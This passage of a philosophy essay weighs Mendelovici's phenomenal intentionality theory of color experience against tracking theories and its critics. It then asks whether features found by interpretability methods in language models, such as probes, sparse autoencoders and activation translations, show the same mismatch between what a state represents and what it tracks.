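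Mendelovici replies that the varying shades seem to belong to the walls as much as the uniform white does, so there is equal reason to treat both as contents. In her view, the experience represents the wall as having one color at face value and really having another, under a certain illumination. This is plausible because someone looking at a shadow on a wall sees it on the wall. Woodward thinks qualities of the experience itself also distinguish seeing an apple from imagining one. Mendelovici suggests instead that imagining an apple has a less rich and perhaps less definite content.

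However, their disagreement weakens the matching argument. Both philosophers accept the phenomenal intentionality theory and introspect the same kind of experience, but they disagree about how many whitenesses it involves. Mendelovici's claim that there is only one kind of quality to find therefore needs more support than introspecting the experience of a white page can provide.

Moods raise a different difficulty for Mendelovici, who thinks that every phenomenal state represents something. On her view, moods represent special emotional qualities that nothing has. Woodward finds it hard to believe that what grief is like consists in misrepresenting a quality that nothing has ever had. Mendelovici answers that her account captures how moods feel, and refers to a separate paper for arguments for it. But a phenomenal intentionality theorist can avoid the problem by denying that moods represent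 anything, since the theory is that all content comes from consciousness, which doesn't imply that every conscious state has content.

### Ott: how does character represent?

Ott (2016), in *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Problem of Representation*, argues that defenders of phenomenal intentionality have not explained how phenomenal character represents anything. He imagines Jane resting her hand on a mossy boulder near a waterfall. Phenomenal character might explain why her experience is about something, but it leaves open why the experience represents the boulder and not the waterfall. A tracking theorist can answer that the boulder caused the experience, but a phenomenal intentionality theorist can't, because then causation would fix the content instead of phenomenal character.

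Ott concludes that the connection has to depend only on the natures of the experience and the boulder. Having more mass than something else is such a relation, but weighing more is not, because weight also depends on gravity. The only suitable relation he can find is resemblance. When Jane looks at a black cube, her experience must in some way have the cube's shape. Resemblance alone is not enough, since twins resemble each other without representing each other. Ott therefore adds that a state represents something only if it belongs to a structured stream of experience that changes systematically as the person moves and explores.

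This proposal works much better for shape than for color. If nothing has edenic blue, the bluish character of an experience does not resemble anything on the cup. Resemblance might connect the experience with the cup's shape, but it cannot explain how the experience attributes blueness to the cup, and that was the case supposed to favor the theory. Ott leaves the nature of color open, so he could avoid this result by holding that cups have colors like those in experience.

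The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two other responses. The first, held by Pautz, Bourget and Jeff Speaks, is that consciousness is itself a relation to something outside the mind, such as a group of abstract properties. Edenic blue could be one of these properties even if nothing has it. This answers Ott directly, but it abandons the aspect view and its simple account of how people represent what does not exist. Mendelovici prefers the second response, that an experience can have content without any relation to the outside world, and that whether it also has such a relation is a separate question.

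Mendelovici offers an answer to that further question in her reply to Woodward. She says that a state is true if things in the world have its content's superficial character, and that this is the right standard because people at least implicitly accept it. Woodward had objected that if contents are aspects of minds, they can match a square tile only if something in the mind is square. Mendelovici replies that superficial characters are just properties of contents, and contents are aspects of mental states. This does not remove the puzzle, because if a tile and an aspect of someone's mind share a superficial character that includes being square, it still looks as if something in the mind is square.

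By 2023, Mendelovici treated the problem as more serious. She compares experience to an internal movie and says nothing in the movie can specify how the world should correspond to it, because any such instruction would be "just more movie". Until someone works out her suggestion about direct reference to experiences, her theory describes what an experience of blue presents better than tracking theories do, but is worse at explaining how an experience could be accurate.

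### The cost of being wrong about every color

If nothing has edenic colors, Mendelovici has to accept that every color experience is false. This is a great deal of error, even though the mistake is useful and people may be right about a cup's shape and position while being wrong about its color.

In *Phenomenal Intentionality and Color Experience*, Matey (2017) argues that the theory has trouble sorting accurate color experiences from inaccurate ones. Some versions leave out properties that should be part of the content, so they count accurate experiences as inaccurate. Others include too much and count inaccurate experiences as accurate. An edenic version seems to have the first problem, because it implies that seeing a ripe tomato as red in daylight is just as inaccurate as seeing a white wall as red under a red lamp. A version on which an experience also represents whatever normally causes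 it in that person may have the second problem, because two observers could both be right when one sees a chip as pure green and the other sees it as slightly bluish.

Matey thinks this matters because biologists, cognitive scientists and engineers use color words in generalizations that resemble laws. For example, a biologist might find that red flowers attract more hummingbirds than white ones. Such generalizations would be hard to understand if nothing were red, so Matey concludes that color words refer to some consistent set of real properties.

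This is good evidence about words, but less clearly about experiences. A biologist could use "red" for a range of reflectances even if the flower looks to her as if it has a quality it lacks. Mendelovici could say that this range is the derived content of the biologist's word. But Mendelovici would still have to explain how the biologist can learn which flowers are red by looking at them, if her experience misrepresents them. Mendelovici answers a similar question about smell in *How reliably misrepresenting olfactory experiences justify true beliefs*. She holds that smells are qualities that nothing has, but that people misrepresent things in the same way on different occasions and can therefore form true and justified beliefs. Someone can learn from a sour smell that milk has gone off, even if the milk has no such quality. The biologist can likewise learn to sort flowers by the redness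 they appear to have, though none of them has it.

Chalmers's distinction between edenic and ordinary content can reduce the problem. A moderate phenomenal intentionality theorist can accept both contents and say that the ordinary one derives from the edenic one together with facts about the environment. Seeing the tomato as red would then be accurate by ordinary standards, though the theorist would still have to explain Matey's case of observers who disagree about green. Mendelovici can accept something similar only by treating the ordinary content as derived representation.

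Anyone who thinks that color experience represents edenic colors, and that nothing has those colors, has to accept that color experience is mistaken, whether or not she grounds its content in consciousness. This error is therefore a reason to doubt premise 3, on which BLUE represents something like edenic blue, but not a reason to prefer tracking once one has accepted that premise. How strong a reason it is depends on how confident a person is that the blue she sees could not be a reflectance. Someone who is unsure can reasonably favor the reflectance view because it would make most color experience accurate.

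## Do features in AI models face the same mismatch?

Like human brains, artificial neural networks have internal states that respond to colors or to words for colors, and researchers label these states by what they seem to stand for. Large language models, which are networks that learn to predict text, have many such states. A model trained only on text has never received light from a colored surface, but we can still ask what its "blue" state tracks and whether it represents something other than what it tracks.

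### How researchers find and label features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then revises the lists, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. These numbers are the model's activations. A model feature is a direction or pattern in them that researchers associate with some property of the input. If h is the list of activations at some layer and d is a list of the same length that defines a direction, the strength of the feature is

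d · h = d1h1 + d2h2 + d3h3 + ...

The simplest way to find a feature is to train a probe. Researchers collect activations from texts about blue things and texts about other things, then fit a formula that separates the two groups. A probe finds only what researchers look for, and its success shows that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder does not need to know in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

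h ≈ a1d1 + a2d2 + a3d3 + ...,

where almost all of the a's are zero. For the phrase "a blue cup", the sum might be mostly 0.9 times one direction plus 0.7 times another. Researchers then look at the texts in which each direction is strongest and choose a label, such as "blue" or "drinking vessels".

They turned to such methods because single neurons, the basic units of a network, often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated things. Cammarata now thinks that researchers misread the evidence and that they can study most neurons directly.

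Other methods describe activations in words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) recently improved one of these, the "Jacobian lens", in *Circuits Updates*. It estimates how activations at a middle layer affect the words the model later produces. Unlike a probe, which labels a state by the inputs that go with it, the lens therefore labels a state by its effects.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into whole paragraphs. They start with two copies of the model they are studying. One copy learns to turn a list of activations into a description, and the other learns to turn the description back into activations. Training rewards both for making the reconstructed activations close to the originals.

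Anthropic, where they work, has changed its research priorities accordingly. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work, which it hoped to reach by breaking them down into interpretable components. The team now concentrates on work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading what a model writes. Whether a label is correct is now a practical question, because Anthropic already uses translations of activations to monitor its models, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

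### What a "blue" feature tracks

Suppose researchers find a feature in a text-trained model that activates strongly on words such as "blue" and "azure", and also where such a word is likely to come next, as at the end of "On a clear day the sky is". They label it "blue". The table shows how this feature would probably respond to four texts.

| Text | Was a blue thing in front of the writer? | Is the feature strong? |
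|---|---|---|
| A witness describes a blue cup as blue | Yes | Yes |
| A liar describes a red cup as blue | No | Yes |
| A witness mentions a blue cup but not its color | Yes | No |
| A novelist describes blue grass on an invented planet | No | Yes |

The feature tracks the use of color words, whether or not anything blue is present. It might respond to "azure" or the French "bleu" as well as to "blue", so it is better described as tracking a pattern in how people write about color.

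The feature does connect indirectly to blue surfaces. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes a chain in which things in the world shape what people do, which in turn shapes their language. That language becomes training data, and training shapes the model's internal numbers. Most people who write that a cup is blue have seen a blue cup, so the feature is somewhat more likely to be strong when the text is about a blue cup.

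But the connection depends entirely on human eyes and human words. In a world where the things people call "blue" had quite different reflectances than they do here, and people's eyes differed in a way that exactly compensated, everyone except physicists might still write the same sentences. A model trained on those sentences would be numerically identical to ours, so nothing in it would depend on which reflectance the blue things had.

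### Label error

Researchers can simply be wrong about what a feature tracks. Suppose an image classifier has a feature labeled "cow", because the feature is strong in nearly all the photographs of cows that researchers have checked. Most of these cows were standing in fields. Testing cows and fields separately might give these results:

| Image | Strength of the "cow" feature |
|---|---|
| Cow in a field | 0.95 |
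| Cow on a beach | 0.10 |
| Empty field | 0.85 |
| Empty beach | 0.02 |

The feature tracks fields, so the label is wrong. The mismatch is between the feature and its description, and the researchers can correct it by testing more images and changing the label.

Neurons in language models provide similar examples. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that one can describe most neurons briefly and predict when they will fire. It also reports a neuron for Colorado that occasionally responds to tornadoes instead. The case resembles the disjunction problem, in which HORSE seemed to mean *horse or cow on a dark night*, but it is easier to deal with. Researchers who only want to describe what the neuron responds to can change the label to "Colorado or, rarely, tornado" without deciding whether the response to tornadoes is a mistake.

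Translations of activations also contain errors. When the text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king whom the text doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such false details usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens. They can identify these errors because they can check the description against the text.

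Mendelovici describes a different kind of mismatch. In her example, BLUE tracks a reflectance but represents a simple quality, and would do so even if nobody had ever labeled it. Better measurement of what BLUE responds to would not remove the difference. To show that a model feature has this kind of mismatch, researchers would need evidence of what it represents that is independent of measurements of what it tracks. With people, that evidence came from psychological role and introspection.

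### What later layers do with a feature

The test of psychological role carries over fairly well, because researchers can change a feature and see what the model does differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models. When they gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". A text description translated from the model's activations suggested that it had planned this ending before it began the second line. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of the first line.

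When the intervention was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Even so, the result shows that the state affects what the model writes later and is not just a response to the mention of a carrot.

It is less clear what the state represents. It might represent rabbits, the word "rabbit", or both. A rhyme depends on how a word sounds, so the model needs information about the word. The edited version produced "house" about as often as "mouse", although a house is not an animal that steals carrots, which suggests that the change affected which words were likely as much as what the poem was about. (The researchers had put both words into the edited description, so this is weak evidence.)

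The same ambiguity arises for the "blue" feature. If strengthening it made a model call a cup blue, that would fit both the content *blue* and the content *the word "blue" comes next*. Better tests would avoid the word, and could instead ask which paint to mix with yellow to match the cup, or which of three unnamed color codes is closest. A model that passed them would be using the feature to reason about colors, not only to choose a word.

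These tests would still not show that the feature represents edenic blue. Unlike a person who only sees that a cup is blue, a language model can easily infer "the cup reflects more short-wavelength light" from "the cup is blue", because its training texts include books on optics. But it may do this as a student of optics does, by drawing on separate information. We would have to know whether the model gets the information from the "blue" feature itself or from something else it has learned, and the two may be hard to distinguish in a network that learned everything from the same texts.

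Another case from the same study looks more like Mendelovici's kind of mismatch. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one Russian case, the translated activations described the user as a native Russian speaker. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model began writing in it. The cause was training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

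One could say that the state tracked slight signs of translated text but represented the user as a Russian speaker, since the model treated the user as one. If so, it was wrong whenever a native English speaker triggered it. But a tracking theorist can explain this without a mismatch. During training, the signs probably did accompany Russian speakers, because Russian speakers had presumably written the original questions. The state could have come to represent Russian speakers in those conditions and then occurred mistakenly in others, as HORSE does when the driver sees a cow. A clear case of Mendelovici's reliable misrepresentation would require the state to have been wrong all along, including during training.

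### What models report about their own states

A language model's report about what its "blue" feature presents to it is evidence about that feature only if the report depends on the feature in much the way we suppose a person's report depends on how a cup looks to her. Philosophers and others have often written that blue seems to be a simple quality on the surface of things, so a model trained on their work would be likely to produce that sentence whether or not any of its states presented such a quality.

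Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested for such dependence in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded a model's activations as it processed a particular word and subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern associated with that word's concept. He then added the pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might be injecting a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 percent of trials.

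These reports depend on the model's internal state, since the concept appeared nowhere in the conversation. But a success rate of 20 percent is low, and Lindsey's experiment tested whether a model can identify a state, not what the state is like or what it represents. A model that correctly labels a thought as being about blue would produce the same label whether the state represented a simple quality, a reflectance or a pattern of word use.

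Activation translation is a more systematic form of self-report, because the network that writes the description starts as a copy of the model it describes. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so one cannot check a description directly. The researchers instead count it as good if the second copy can use it to rebuild the activation. They measure this by

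1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation),

which is 0 for a useless description and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The score was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the researchers had first taught both copies with summaries of text, and it rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 with further training.

A high score shows that the description preserves much of the information in the activation, but a description can be useful for reconstruction without correctly interpreting the activation's content. Suppose one description is "a blue cup" and another is "text in which someone calls a cup blue". If the second copy can rebuild the activation equally well from either, the score is no evidence for one over the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the training goal requires a description to be related in meaning to the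 activation.

Many of the copies' descriptions are about text, mentioning a poem's structure or the final token. These descriptions provide little evidence about whether the model's states represent text or the world, because the copies first learned to write descriptions from summaries of text, and the style of those summaries persisted through later training.

The argument from color used people's introspection to find a positive quality that no description of a reflectance includes. No experiment on models has yet found anything comparable. Researchers can check whether a model accurately reports which state occurred, because they chose the state or can check the text, but they cannot yet check a report about how something seems to the model, if anything does.

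### Similarities among colors in language models

Structural mismatch is easier to investigate. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that researchers can ask people how similar pairs of colors are, arrange the answers in a table, and recover the color wheel from it.

 

The same question can go to a language model, or researchers can compare its activations directly.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes two encouraging early results. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the relations among color terms in language models partly matched those in CIELAB, a color space in which distances approximate how different two colors look to people. In 2022, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few color terms with the codes computers use to display them, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, and asked for the codes of other terms. The model did well,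 although it had learned only from text.

A plausible explanation is that people use words for similar colors in similar ways. "Red" and "orange" both occur near "sunset" and "flame", so giving them similar activations would help a model predict words.

The later paper *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from a language model to predict people's judgments of similarity among everyday objects. The predictions were right 52.4 percent of the time, below the ceiling of about 67.7 percent set by disagreement among people. They failed most often when people had judged by color. The seven dimensions with the highest failure rates were yellow, green, black, red, orange, sand-colored and white.

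The most detailed recent study is *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* by Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026). They tested five text-only models and one that also learned from images, all small by current standards. One of their datasets has 8,521 color descriptions in ten languages, such as "dark green" and "dull teal", each paired with a position in CIELAB. For each layer of a model, they measured how similar every pair of descriptions was in the model's activations and how similar the corresponding colors were in CIELAB. They then scored how well the two sets of similarities matched, where 0 means no match and 1 means a perfect match.

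| Measure, for the text-only models | Result |
|---|---|
| Best match with CIELAB, in samples of 122 English descriptions | 0.20 to 0.26 |
| Match at the final layer, in the same samples | 0.08 to 0.17 |
| Best match for descriptions with a basic color term, such as "bright red" | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Best match for descriptions without one, such as "dull teal" | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Match between languages, before the first layer | about 0.6 to 0.7 |
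| Match between languages, at the final layer | about 0.3 to 0.6 |

The models agree better across languages than with human judgments of color similarity. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how languages name colors rather than how colors look.

Even the modest match with CIELAB may overstate what the models have learned about color. In three of the five models, the match was highest before the first layer, where a description's activations are just an average over its words. "Dark green" and "light green" are similar there partly because they share a word, and the colors they name also tend to be similar. This would help explain why descriptions with basic color terms matched so much better.

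The study also tested whether activations contain usable information about color. A probe on one model could tell warm colors from cool ones with 96.7 percent accuracy, but this task requires only a rough division of the color wheel. Loyola and colleagues report that a closer match with CIELAB correlated with better performance. Their clearest example is a correlation of 0.70 across the layers of one model on one dataset. They calculated 120 correlations, of which only 15 were statistically significant, when about 6 would be expected by chance. Much larger models might do better, as GPT-3 did in its day, so these results do not set a limit on what a model can learn from text.

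Models that learn from images can come closer to people. *Beyond Color Geometry* (Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, 2026) compared sixteen networks with human judgments of color similarity. The closest match was CLIP, a model that learned to pair images with captions.

### What a match in structure would mean

Suppose a text-trained model did recover the similarities among colors perfectly. It would have the structure of human color experience without having eyes or responding to reflectances. This is possible because human writing reflects that structure. For example, human vision makes purple look closer to blue than to green, and people write about the colors accordingly.

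Whether this would be a structural mismatch depends on what the model tracks. If its features track patterns in the use of color words, there is no mismatch, because the similarities among the features match those among the patterns. If they instead track reflectances by way of human writers, there is a mismatch, because the similarities among the features follow human experience rather than reflectances. The dispute about Maxwell and Mabel then has a counterpart in models. A model trained on the writings of Mabel's species would learn the similarities she experiences, even if both species were writing about the same surfaces.

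A perfect match would also leave the qualitative question open. Suppose three features lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from one another, and so do red, orange and green on some scale. Three towns along a straight road could also be 1, 2 and 3 kilometers apart, so the distances alone don't make the features represent the colors rather than the towns. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more generally that if a structural match were enough for representation, almost anything would represent almost anything else, because such matches are so easy to find.

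Someone without color vision could learn from books that purple is closer to blue than to green, and a language model may be able to learn the same thing. If so, words can convey the structure of color experience, but there is no reason to think that they also convey purple's bluish quality. In the human debate, then, an account of how a mental state gets the right structure would not yet explain how it represents that quality.

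### What tracking theories imply

Tracking theories can assign contents to model features if training takes the place of evolution or learning. But different theories assign different contents to the "blue" feature, as they did in the case of the frog.

| Theory | Likely content of the "blue" feature | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | *a word like "blue" belongs here* | training favored the feature for indicating this |
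| Millikan | the same, or *the thing under discussion is blue* | depends on what later layers needed in order to succeed |
| Fodor | *text of a certain kind* | blue things affect the feature only through text |
| Optimal functioning | unclear | a model has no obvious good of its own |

The entry for Fodor follows from his two counterfactuals. If text about blue things didn't activate the feature, blue things wouldn't activate it either. But if writers began using "blue" for yellow things, the same text would still activate it.

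Each of these theories makes a feature's content depend on something the feature tracks, so a tracking theorist will never find a mismatch between what it represents and what it tracks. She can still find errors, such as a model calling a lemon blue, and wrong labels. But nobody has independent knowledge of what a model feature represents, so for now model features, like the frog example, cannot be used to refute a tracking theory.

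### Reference at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have states that are about the world, and not just about text. They call the question of whether models have such states the "vector grounding problem", because the states are vectors, or lists of numbers. On their view, a state represents something in the world only if it has the right causal and informational connections with that thing and a history that gives it the function of carrying that information.

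They think an indirect connection can meet the first requirement. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it from others. A language model is one more link in such a chain.

The second requirement is harder to meet, because the immediate task in training is to predict the next token, which involves only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to a later stage, in which people rank a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. When people rank answers by whether they are true, they compare them with the world, so the model acquires the further function of producing true statements and misrepresents when it fails to do so. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model trained only on written moves in the board game Othello developed an internal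 record of the positions on the board, apparently because this helped it predict legal moves.

Surprisingly, their view separates content from similarity of structure. They argue that CLIP does not represent the world, because matching images with captions gives it no function that depends on how the world is. Yet CLIP came closest to human judgments of color similarity. If both claims are right, a text-only model whose color space matched those judgments less closely could represent blue while CLIP did not.

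Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this borrows too much from theories about animals. A frog that snaps at the wrong things goes hungry, so its visual states are tested against the world. Human raters, who are themselves in touch with the world, judge a language model's output, and training selects for adequate language. On Cojocariu's view, a child who learns the word "cat" adds it to a connection she already has from encountering cats, whereas a model has only the words.

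The objection is not decisive as it stands. Raters can look things up or observe them directly, and a function can depend on the world through other people. But the objection has more force for color than for uranium. Someone who learns about uranium from a book can understand it as a heavy metal that gives off radiation, and she has encountered metals before. Nobody learns what blue looks like from a book. A model could refer to blue through its connection with human speakers, as someone without color vision can, and still have no state that presents the quality those speakers see.

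Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on human practice, but he denies that they refer as people do. He accepts an argument, which he credits to Mandelkern and Linzen and to Koch, that words in training data already have a history of referring to things and that a model can inherit this history. He adds that reference is more a whole pattern of use than a link between one word and one thing. The pattern includes drawing distinctions, accepting corrections and carrying on a discussion, and training turns traces of it into numbers.

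If a model inherits what its color words refer to from human usage, it also inherits the dispute about color. If the human word "blue" refers to a range of reflectances, so does the model's, although the model has never responded to light. But if the word refers to edenic blue, and nothing has edenic blue, the model's word refers to a property that neither the model nor anyone who wrote its training data has ever tracked. What the model's state represents would then differ from what it tracks. This would not be new evidence for the mismatch argument, because one would first have to accept Mendelovici's view of human color experience.

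### Why a model without consciousness has nothing to mismatch

On the phenomenal intentionality theory, all original content comes from consciousness. If a language model is not conscious, its "blue" feature has no original content, though it still tracks patterns in the use of color words and affects what the model writes. There would then be no mismatch, because a mismatch requires a represented property as well as a tracked one. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature but has no original content.

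A defender of the theory can still say that a model's output is about cups and colors, as a printed sentence is. The sentence "the cup is blue" gets its content from the readers who understand it and from the writers whose words the model learned from, so it can be false. But this error is a mismatch between a sentence and a cup, not between what a feature tracks and how things seem to the model.

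She can also accept most of what interpretability researchers say about features, if she treats features as Mendelovici treats the unconscious states that cognitive scientists describe. Someone who monitors a model for signs of deception needs to know what a feature responds to and what it leads the model to do. Label error is a serious problem for this work, which may not depend at all on whether features have original content.

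If a model were conscious, the theory would imply that its states represent whatever their phenomenal character presents, which might be nothing like blue. A feature that tracked the use of color words could have a phenomenal character that no human has experienced, or it could have none even if other states of the model had some. Mendelovici's kind of mismatch would be possible, but finding it would require knowing what it is like to be the model. We could not learn that by measuring the feature's causes and effects, and the experiments on self-report are not yet close to establishing it.
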